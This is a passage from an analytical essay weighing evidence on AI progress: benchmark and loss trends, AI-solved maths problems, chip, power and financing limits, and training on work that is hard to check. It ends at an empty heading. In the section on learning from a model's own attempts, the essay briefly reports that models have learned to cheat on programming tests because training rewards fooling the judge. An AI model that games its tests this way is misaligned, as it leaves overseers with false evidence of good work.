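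The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index, which appears to give more weight to programming by agents. METR therefore limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. OpenAI's data on its researchers' everyday work, which is less tidy than such tasks, show much slower growth than benchmark trends would lead one to expect.

### The prediction error of OpenAI's base models

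Jakub Pachocki's figures track the loss of OpenAI's base models on the company's own code, which is their average error in predicting it. This measure avoids many problems with benchmarks. Nobody has to choose a success rate or estimate how long a task would take a person. The test does not become too easy until models approach the lowest possible loss, and a model cannot improve its score by exploiting faulty grading software. A comparison over time could still mislead if OpenAI changed the code being predicted, or if similar code got into the training data.

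GPT-4 reached a loss of about 0.91 in 2023. The loss then barely changed until late 2025, except in GPT-4.5, before falling to about 0.76 in 2026. On this measure, progress almost stopped for more than two years and then became very fast.

Even the low figure for 2026 is no better than older trends would predict. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the 2020 scaling law implies that loss falls 12% a year, or about 32% over three years. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% in more than three years. The comparison is rough because researchers fitted the scaling law to other kinds of text, and OpenAI was putting a growing share of its compute into reinforcement learning, which does not lower this loss.

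Time horizons doubled faster than ever while the loss was flat, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning more than made up for the pause in pretraining. OpenAI's newest models combine these methods with better base models. A forecaster might reasonably expect this to speed up progress again, but if the recent fall in loss came from an unusually large increase in pretraining, the gain may not recur.

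### Solved problems in mathematics

Open mathematical problems are a demanding test of AI because nobody invented them for that purpose and their solutions can't be in the training data. In August 2026, METR checked five well-known lists of such problems, including David Hilbert's list from 1900, for *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). It found only three problems that people had solved with AI's help that year, and called this weak evidence of acceleration.

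The evidence became much stronger within two months. In September an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem, in 88 hours. On October 6 OpenAI published solutions to 372 long-standing problems, after giving its agents about 4,000 to try. A typical solution took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with one of the company's public models, according to *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the solved problems included 90 of the 500 most important open problems in one ranking.

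The most useful comparison with earlier years comes from *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder posted on LessWrong in December 2026. It ranks math problems by how often papers mention them, then counts how many were resolved in each period, whether by people or AI systems. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before the post, more than in 1992 through 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four. The post also tests whether AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which disprove a claim with a single case. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

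This is an extraordinary increase, but it could have happened without any acceleration in AI's underlying ability. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a typical problem, and the odds improve tenfold each year. If researchers give it 4,000 problems, it solves about 4 in the first year, 40 in the second and 360 in the third. People might not notice 4 solutions but would notice 360, even though the odds improved by the same factor each year.

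The count also depends on how hard people try. AI companies targeted famous problems and tried thousands at once, so a backlog of problems that had recently come within AI's reach was solved at about the same time. The next solutions will have to come from harder problems, and fewer famous ones remain. A lower count in 2027 would therefore not necessarily mean that AI had stopped improving. Progress would be easier to judge if OpenAI published the problems its agents failed to solve, because other researchers could then test each new model on them.

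### Discoveries in other fields

METR's survey of discoveries also covered software flaws and algorithms. Reports of flaws rose sharply. The developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, at least 18 of them found by AI. By then, the main American database had added as many new flaws as in all of 2025.

Part of the increase probably came from people searching more and finding less serious flaws. Companies have spent heavily on using AI to look for flaws, and at several projects the number of severe flaws rose less than the total. In the first half of 2026, the number of recorded flaws rose by 45%, but the number that attackers are known to have exploited rose by only 10%. That difference may shrink, because attackers often start to exploit a flaw months or years after it is discovered.

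METR looked at how algorithms had improved over time in seven cases and found no clear acceleration. For example, the chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the standard rating scale since 2013, measured on fixed hardware, with almost no contribution from AI. METR found this puzzling because AI had recently beaten several individual records. It suggested that AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret.

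One of the seven histories changed sharply soon afterwards. Multiplying two square tables of numbers (matrices) with *n* rows each takes a number of steps that grows roughly as *n*<sup>ω</sup>, and mathematicians try to prove that ω can be smaller. Six improvements after 2010 lowered the best proven value from 2.3737 to 2.3713. OpenAI's October results lowered it to 2.25, a reduction about 50 times as large as those six combined. Nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. The result shows how quickly a conclusion of "no acceleration" can become outdated, but the other six histories measure programs that people can use, and AI had not visibly changed their pace by August.

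### Support for each forecast

| Measure | Change in pace | Forecast it supports |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Doubling time fell from about 7.5 to 4.3 months | Acceleration around 2024, uncertain since |
| Epoch AI's index | Two to three times as steep for reasoning models | Acceleration around 2024, uncertain since |
| WeirdML | None detected | Steady pace |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Continuing acceleration, at one company |
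| Loss of OpenAI's base models | Almost flat from 2023 to 2025, then a rapid fall | Slowdown in pretraining, now over |
| Solved mathematical problems | From a record of 4 a year to 32 in six months | Steady pace or acceleration |
| Reported software flaws | Sharp rise in 2026 | Acceleration, partly from more searching |
| Algorithm records | No clear change by August 2026, one large gain since | Mostly steady pace |

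The acceleration in programming and mathematics around 2024 is well established, because it appears in several measures and remains after allowing for a one-time jump. The case for another acceleration since October 2025 is weaker and depends mainly on Anthropic's internal data. None of the broad measures of capability shows a slowdown.

A slowdown that began now could take a long time to detect, though. If the time horizon went back to doubling every seven and a half months, it would triple over the next year instead of growing sevenfold, leaving the best model's horizon less than half as long as the current trend predicts. METR's interval for Mythos Preview runs from about half to three times the central estimate, so one measurement of similar quality would not be enough to detect the change reliably.

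## Whether chips, electricity and money can keep growing

A slowdown in AI may show up in the supply of chips, electricity and money before it does in test scores. Fusion stalled when its next major step required ITER, a machine that funders were slow to pay for. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is more than ITER's latest estimated cost, and several companies are already building larger data centres. If cost does stop them from building the next one, it will be at a price far above ITER's.

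### How fast computing power is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after ChatGPT's success. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

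Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than raw computing power, because it also depends on a chip's memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. It rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch AI, which made the estimate, expects this growth to slow. By its calculations, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200, but the next model will have only about 2.2 times the GB300's. These figures describe what the hardware could do, and in a check with one real model, the GB300 achieved about half the calculated rate.

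The power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which held the record in September 2026, can draw about 946 megawatts. By November, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

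The sites now under construction would not keep up this pace. The largest, which Microsoft is building in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, but doubling every ten months would give about 3,600. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because a company could still start a larger site and finish it by then. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt.

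If the record kept doubling every ten months, the largest site at the start of 2031 would draw about 33 gigawatts and, at today's cost per gigawatt, cost about $1.3 trillion. Such a site is probably AI's closest equivalent to ITER, but developers could construct it one building at a time and use each one as soon as it was ready. They can also link several sites together.

A training run costs much less than the data centre it runs in, because it uses the chips for only a few months. 80,000 Hours estimates that the final run for GPT-4 cost about $40 million. A run with 1,000 times as much compute, which should be possible around 2028, would cost about $6 billion and need a data centre worth about $60 billion. A further hundredfold increase would require trillions of dollars.

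### Sources of growth that will run out

AI companies got much of their computing power by taking over existing resources. Steve Newman gives several examples in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026). Before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Graphics chips perform huge numbers of calculations at once, which training a language model also requires, and chip factories can switch between designs fairly easily. Newman estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. Epoch AI's figure of 3.3-fold growth a year implies only about 190-fold over the same period, but new factories alone could hardly have supplied even that.

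AI has little existing chipmaking capacity left to take over from other products. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all of the world's leading AI chips. AI uses just under 60% of the output of its advanced 3-nanometre process in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, and phones and ordinary processors use most of the rest. Taking over the remaining output would give AI only about two-thirds more than it has now. If chip designs improve by 30% a year, TSMC must nearly double its output of AI chips each year for computing power to grow 2.5-fold annually. At that rate, AI would use up the remaining output in about nine months.

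The leading developers have also been increasing their share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20% of all working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total was tripling. If the two companies started at 20% and these growth rates continued for both of them and for the world, they would have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the world's supply.

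Training runs have also become longer. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* gives Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth in training compute since 2018: 1.7-fold a year from more chips, 1.5-fold from longer runs and 1.4-fold from faster chips. If a three-month run became 1.5 times as long every year, it would take almost two years after five years of growth, and its methods would be out of date before it finished. Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI therefore expected in 2025 that training compute would grow only 2.5- to 3-fold a year once runs stopped getting longer.

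### Factories, lithography machines and memory

Once AI chips take up all the capacity of existing chip factories, further growth will depend on new ones. TSMC can upgrade a factory in about two years, but a new one takes four to five, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Each factory also needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the most advanced ones and takes 12 to 18 months to deliver an order.

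Memory is a separate bottleneck. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough to keep them running. It now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. In 2025, shortages of this memory and of the packaging that joins it to the processor limited AI chip output more than the supply of processors did, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Memory makers have responded by shifting production away from consumer electronics, according to SemiWiki, which helps for now but is another source of growth they can use only once.

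80,000 Hours works out how slowly compute might grow when these limits apply. Even at full capacity, ASML might supply only enough machines for world chip output to grow 20% a year from 2029. This figure draws on remarks by Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, total computing power would grow by a factor of

1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56

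a year. The time needed for a hundredfold increase is ln(100) divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in compute | Years for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's growth in 2024 and 2025 | 4-fold | 3.3 |
| World total in 2025 | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Chips sold, at the pace since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 5.0 |
| Output up 30% a year, efficiency 30% | 1.69-fold | 8.8 |
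| Output up 20% a year, efficiency 30% | 1.56-fold | 10.4 |

The 20% ceiling may be too low. ASML plans to raise its capacity for two of its main types of machine by about 30% in 2027, according to Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*. But even if ASML could do that every year, a hundredfold increase would still take more than twice as long as at threefold growth.

80,000 Hours estimates that if compute grows about 50% a year, progress that used to take two years would take three to five. The range is reasonable because nobody knows how much a slowdown in compute growth would affect algorithmic progress. Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been tripling every year, and compute growth then fell to 50%. If efficiency kept tripling, two years of progress would take just under three years. If efficiency growth slowed as much as compute growth, because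 researchers could no longer expand their experiments as quickly, it would take about five.

A war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply much more abruptly. In February 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of a Chinese invasion before 2030 at 25%. Developers would keep the chips they had already installed, and 80,000 Hours thinks new factories elsewhere could restore supply within a couple of years.

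### Electricity and local opposition

At the current rate of chip sales, AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, according to 80,000 Hours, and a tenfold expansion by 2030 would bring that to 40% or more. That estimate is too high if "tenfold" refers to the amount of computing, because chips become more energy-efficient each year. Heffernan cites an improvement of about 34% a year. After two years at that rate, ten times as much computing would need about 5.6 times as much electricity, or 22% of the US supply. But even this would require an enormous number of new power plants within a few years, and large American plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

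AI companies can afford to pay far more for electricity than other customers do. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $0.9 billion a year to operate, including its power. Its $38 billion construction cost, spread over five years, comes to $7.6 billion a year. Tripling the operating costs would raise the total by only about a fifth. High prices would encourage power companies to build, but would not speed up permits or grid connections much.

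High prices also make data centres unpopular with people who share the same grid. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers*. Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

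A local vote can stop one project, but the developer can go elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, is renting capacity at five new sites from several developers. Each rejection still causes delays, because suitable sites are scarce: they need a large power connection and permits as well as land. State or national restrictions would be much harder to avoid. A change in regulation can add a lot to the cost of a technology that already works, as happened with nuclear power.

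### Revenue, losses and spending commitments

The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that if the leading companies kept tripling their revenue every year, it would equal the whole world economy in about six years. The paper does not consider this a reasonable forecast, and argues that within six years either revenue growth must slow or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

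In the spring of 2026, several developers worried that they had bought too little computing power, according to *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026), and the price of renting chips rose by about 30%. Anthropic normally reserves computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand grew so quickly that it had to buy another $5 billion worth at short notice and much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

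By autumn, investors were more worried about customer demand. OpenAI's quarterly revenue growth had fallen to 18%, according to Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026). That rate would still nearly double revenue in a year. Business spending on AI models rose 42% in July, only 1.5% in August and September, and 8.9% in the month to October 23, according to data from the payments company Ramp. UA.News' *TechCrunch：8月至9月AI令牌支出仅增长1.5%* attributes the slowdown partly to price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic, and partly to companies setting budgets and switching to cheaper models. Usage kept growing, so the slowdown does not show that the models had become less useful. But the price cuts are an example of the price competition that Marcus warned about.

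Anthropic's accounts, which it published before its planned stock market listing, give the clearest picture of what investors are paying for. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports these figures for the third quarter of 2026:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter |
| Operating result | Loss of $0.6 billion, after a profit of $1.0 billion |
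| Net loss | $23.3 billion, mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes |
| Spending commitments | $895 billion, mostly for computing |
| Part due within 12 months | $70 billion |
| Part due by the end of 2030 | $448 billion |

The operating loss is a better guide to the business than the net loss, and it was small compared with revenue. The spending commitments are a larger risk than the operating loss. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it must pay for most of the commitments from future revenue or new funding. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If revenue grew by 20% a year, Anthropic would take in about $440 billion by the end of 2030. That is roughly what it has promised to spend by then, so nothing would be left for staff or other costs. If revenue grew by 50% a year, it would take in about $770 billion.

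Investors therefore need to expect growth well above 20% a year, though much slower than in 2026, to believe that Anthropic can honour its contracts. They need to expect far faster growth to believe that its compute can keep growing at the recent pace. The company was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing in the third quarter, and that figure has been growing fourfold annually. Two more years of such growth would bring it to about $640 billion a year. By comparison, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest data-centre owners' total investment for 2026 at nearly $700 billion.

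Those owners, which include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, paid for most of the early expansion from their profits. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that their investment would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, so further growth would increasingly depend on borrowing.

Investors have so far been willing to lend money for AI chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. A separate company borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments are meant to repay the debt. Investors committed $34.5 billion. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips are used, guaranteed $30 billion of the debt, most of which carries 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee and carries 8.5% interest. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage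 of money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

That was in August. By October, banks were reducing their guarantees on loans for chips, and borrowing had become more expensive for cloud companies with low credit ratings, according to Inc. Russia. Larger borrowers could still get credit, and banks had just arranged $60 billion for Anthropic's chips. The guarantees also concentrate the risk, because if Anthropic could not pay, Broadcom would owe money just as it lost one of its main sources of orders.

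### What a fall in investment would do

Investment could fall before AI reaches any physical limit, as government funding for fusion did. But compute would keep growing for some time, because the chips that companies had already bought would still work and new ones would add to them. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so at the end of that year about two-thirds of it was less than a year old. Suppose the stock stands at 3 units, of which companies bought 2 in the past year, and each dollar buys 40% more computing power every year. If spending then stopped growing, or fell by half and stayed there, the stock would grow as follows, ignoring chips that wear out:

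| Year | Growth if spending stays flat | Growth if spending halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 2 | 1.7-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 3 | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 4 | 1.5-fold | 1.4-fold |

A fall in investment would therefore slow AI progress sharply without stopping it. The slowdown would also be delayed, because part of each year's spending pays for data centres and equipment that won't be used until later years, as Dylan Patel explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

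A fall in funding did much more damage to fusion than it would do to AI. When the United States closed the TFTR fusion reactor, nobody else had a use for the machine, and its research ended. If an AI company failed, its lenders could lease its chips to a competitor. The AI industry would also still have revenue, which You and Bye expect would keep growing for a while even if the models stopped improving, as more people learned to use them.

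Developers could suffer more than the table suggests. A company that could no longer raise money would have to use more of its chips to serve customers and fewer for experiments. Its research could then slow even as the world's total compute grew.

### Whether revenue could remove the bottlenecks

Since 2025, Epoch AI has expected compute growth to slow, for two reasons. Investors are unlikely to increase funding a thousandfold at once, so they expand in steps and wait to see the returns. Each step also takes longer than the last. A developer can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, so a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

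Spending growth has not slowed yet. The forecast started from OpenAI's compute spending in mid-2025, which had been growing 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI now estimates that compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. But companies can increase spending quickly while there are still chips to divert from other uses, so it will be clearer whether this growth can last when they need new factories.

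The main counterargument, from 80,000 Hours, is that AI companies would pay for more chip factories and power plants if a shortage of them were holding back trillions of dollars in revenue. TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the past five years, less than the cost of five one-gigawatt data centres. With much larger orders, it could expand faster than it ever has.

Money cannot remove the delay, however. A new factory takes four to five years, so revenue that arrives in 2029 cannot buy chips from a new factory in 2030. Someone would have to order the factory years earlier, based on a forecast of that revenue. Chipmakers have good reason to be cautious, since they would be left with empty factories if the forecast proved wrong.

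Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, total investment in AI would also have to more than double each year to keep their compute growing fourfold annually. Epoch AI expects that investment to be about $1 trillion in 2027. Even if it only doubled each year after that, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or 7 to 8% of the world's current economic output.

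AI companies could pay for that only if their revenue kept tripling every year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would then grow from $105 billion a year in August 2026 to about $8.5 trillion a year by August 2030. Recent growth has been slower. SemiAnalysis estimated Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in late July and about $74 billion in October, a pace that would roughly double it in a year. If both companies doubled their revenue every year, they would take in about $1.7 trillion a year by August 2030. That would pay for many new factories and power plants, but not for another four years of compute growth at the recent pace.

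## Whether progress extends to work that is hard to check

Even if AI companies can keep buying chips, they could run out of good ways to use them. Training needs a signal that separates good output from bad. Developers have many such signals for mathematics and programming, but far fewer for running a project or judging an argument. Most measurements of AI progress cover tasks that a computer can grade, so people who agree on the measurements can still disagree about what comes next. If the skills AI learns on these tasks carry over to other work, it may soon be able to do most jobs. If they don't, AI progress in much of the economy could slow while compute is still growing.

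### The shortage of text

The first worry about training signal was that text would run out. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that developers would probably use up the available high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they estimated that people had published about 300 trillion usable tokens, and that developers would be training on all of them between 2026 and 2032. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens to train its Llama 3 models in 2024. A training set of that size would reach 300 trillion in a little over three years if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

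Running out of text would not stop progress immediately. In the formula that Hoffmann's team published in 2022, limited data adds 0.084 to the loss of a model trained on 15 trillion tokens and 0.036 to the loss of one trained on 300 trillion. Larger models would still lower the loss, but extra compute would not reduce the 0.036 without more data or a better method.

Before the text ran out, developers found another source of data in the models' own attempts at checkable tasks. 80,000 Hours thinks this largely solved the data shortage. While investigating Anthropic, METR saw no major limit in data, compute or algorithms that would hold the company back over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as it investigated.

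### How models learn from their own attempts

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks produces new data as well as a better model. Developers can keep the attempts that software marked correct and use them to train the next model. That model solves some problems the previous one could not, and those solutions become training examples for the next round.

A model that solves 10,000 of 100,000 problems produces 10,000 worked solutions. These can be better training data than most text on the internet, because they include every step of the reasoning and software has confirmed the answers.

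Developers can also let a model think for a long time and then train a new model to give the same answers immediately. The new model can then think for a long time about harder problems. DeepMind used essentially this process for AlphaZero, which became superhuman at Go within a couple of days without studying any human games. The rules of Go determine who won, so AlphaZero always had reliable feedback.

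Both methods fail without a reliable judge, and they fail sooner on harder tasks. Suppose a judge accepts every good attempt but also accepts 5% of the bad ones. If a tenth of the attempts are good, almost a third of the accepted ones are bad. If only one attempt in a hundred is good, most of the accepted ones are bad:

| Good attempts | Bad attempts that the judge accepts | Share of accepted attempts that are bad |
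|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 31% |
| 1% | 5% | 83% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9% |

Training makes the problem worse, because it rewards anything that fools the judge. Models such as GPT-5.6 Sol have learned to cheat even in programming, where tests are fairly reliable, and business plans and research proposals have no tests.

### Work that nobody can practise

Sceptics point out that most professional work, like writing a business plan, is harder to check than a program. Software engineers, for example, spend much of their time deciding what to build, coordinating with colleagues and making sense of huge amounts of existing code, so faster coding helps with only part of their job.

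Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that automatic checking isn't enough either. Software can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item from an online shop, yet models have learned to use ordinary websites much more slowly than to program. Patel gives several reasons, including a lack of good visual training data, but he thinks people underrate the difficulty of practising. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program and ask each to add the same feature, but can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them.

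Developers can build imitations of popular websites for agents to practise on, though this still takes a lot of human labour. Patel expects rapid progress once AI can build the imitations itself. But nobody can build an accurate imitation of an election, a lawsuit or a new company. Results take months or years, and the developer can't rerun events to find out which decision mattered. People learn from a handful of such experiences, but models need far more examples, about a million times as many by Patel's rough estimate.

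### Learning on the job

New employees often take six months or more to become useful, because they have to learn how their organisation works. A language model can't learn this way, because its parameters stay fixed after release. It can use what a customer tells it during a task, but the experience doesn't change the model. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

Updating the parameters after every task would cause a different problem. A neural network stores what it learns across the same connections, so learning something new tends to overwrite what it learned before. Researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in small networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large ones. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the human brain avoids it by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus while the neocortex changes slowly.

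In 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had evidence the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In the second half of 2026, Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* still described continual learning as a huge missing capability. As a substitute, developers kept notes in large collections of text files and used software to pick which ones the agent should read at a given moment. The software often picked irrelevant notes, so Claude might end an answer about fruit flies by explaining how they relate to the user's job search.

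A partial solution might not help much. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that an agent that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a colleague picks up in 5 or 10. Another reader notes that each company would need its own copy of the model and would have to start teaching again whenever it switched to a newer model.

Patel also thinks AI companies are wasting valuable information. They spend 30 to 50% of their compute on serving users, whose work would reveal the mistakes a model makes in real organisations, but almost none of this improves the model. He revised his forecasts after METR's report on Anthropic in November, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time*, so his essay may not reflect his current view of how long these problems will last.

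### Why checkable training might be enough

AI companies are betting that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks will learn general habits, such as making a plan, noticing mistakes and recovering from them. OpenAI's o1 is some evidence for this, because it became better at legal reasoning although the company does not seem to have trained it for that. But Amodei told Patel that models may get worse on long inputs if their developers trained them only on shorter ones. Patel takes this as a sign that skills from short tasks don't automatically carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

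Models can also grade other models. Recognising a good business strategy is usually easier than thinking of one, so a model may be able to judge work that it could not have produced. However, the table above shows that a moderately good judge improves a model much less when good attempts are rare than when the model already succeeds fairly often.

The third reply is that a long enough working memory could replace continual learning. If a model could hold six months of a company's documents and conversations in its working memory, it might not need to change its parameters. Someone who read 250 words a minute through six months of working days would read about 15 million words. Developers have greatly increased how much text a model can process at once, but the computer memory needed grows with the text. Patel doubts that AI companies could afford to keep an ever-growing record for every customer.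 He also suspects that models need to compress their experience, as people do, to draw general lessons from it.

Pathways AI finds that efforts to extend reinforcement learning beyond easily checked tasks have not produced large gains so far. It says that even in software engineering, models have worse judgement than an intern in many areas, although they can solve open research problems.

### Tests of realistic work

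The best-known test of office work is OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. Professionals write tasks based on their own jobs, such as a legal brief or an engineering plan, and other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. On the same measure, OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

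These results are strong evidence against the claim that models improve only where software can check the answer. But each GDPval task comes with clear instructions and all the files the model needs, and requires only a single piece of work. The tasks therefore don't test the parts of a job that sceptics think are hardest, such as working out what a client wants or remembering why a similar plan failed last year.

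Other evidence from outside mathematics and programming is less systematic. In January 2026 Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, said that AI's analysis looked insightful for a few sentences and then turned out to be "all garbage". By May he said that agents did in hours or days what had taken highly qualified staff weeks or months. In March, The New York Times found that most people preferred AI's writing to that of famous authors, including Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin. But readers can compare two pieces of writing in minutes, so developers can collect their preferences in bulk and train on them, which they can't do with the success or failure of businesses.

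In its original study of time horizons, METR tested whether messiness slows progress by scoring tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment or a mistake that can't be undone. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate as on the tidy ones. However, no task had more than eight of the features, and METR thought that writing a good research paper would have at least nine.

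In November 2026, METR's update by Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continued to improve rapidly at some kinds of work but remained weaker at tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for training as well as measurement, because a model that can't tell a good argument from a bad one can't teach another model to argue well.

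OpenAI's data on its researchers' work show that checkability is only part of the explanation. From August to October, agents succeeded at an estimated 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Software is usually easier to check than a report, so by the sceptics' argument agents should have done better at building infrastructure. The communication tasks may simply have been easier, or their mistakes harder to spot. OpenAI found that seemingly finished work often needed substantial correction.

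Agents at OpenAI have also improved quickly at longer tasks. They completed 13% of tasks of four to eight hours in March and 35% in October, a 3.6-fold rise in the odds of success. For tasks of two to four hours, the odds rose 2.9-fold. Naam is right in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these figures fall well short of what benchmark trends would predict, but they don't look like a stall.

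### Forecasting world events

Forecasting is an intermediate case because it calls for judgement about politics and business, and the answer may take months to arrive, but eventually everyone can see who was right. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores from a series of Metaculus contests between a team of the best AI forecasting programs and a team of professionals. A score of zero means the teams tied, and a negative score means the professionals won.

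| Season | AI team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in the summer of 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant. People still took the top four individual places, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest that ended in September, AI systems came first, second and fifth.

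AI forecasters caught up with human ones partly because developers can test them repeatedly on past events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that a developer can give a program only the information available before a past event, ask for a forecast, then change the program and try again. People can't practise this way because they can't forget the outcome. So slow feedback is less of an obstacle when good records exist.

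AI may also need less judgement than a person for the same task. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, from Telling the Future, argues that human forecasters often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take them too long. An AI system can do a week's research in half an hour, so it can base nearly every part of a forecast on historical records. The writer, who has worked with one of the AI forecasting companies, used to think AI would struggle because it lacks the feel for events that people get from living.

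AI has done less well on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. In a test around 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts in 2026 still thought it trailed the best human forecasters. Conditional questions are also much harder to practise. Only one candidate wins an election, so nobody learns what would have happened under the other. Many business and policy decisions have the same problem.

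### Easy questions and unreliable answers

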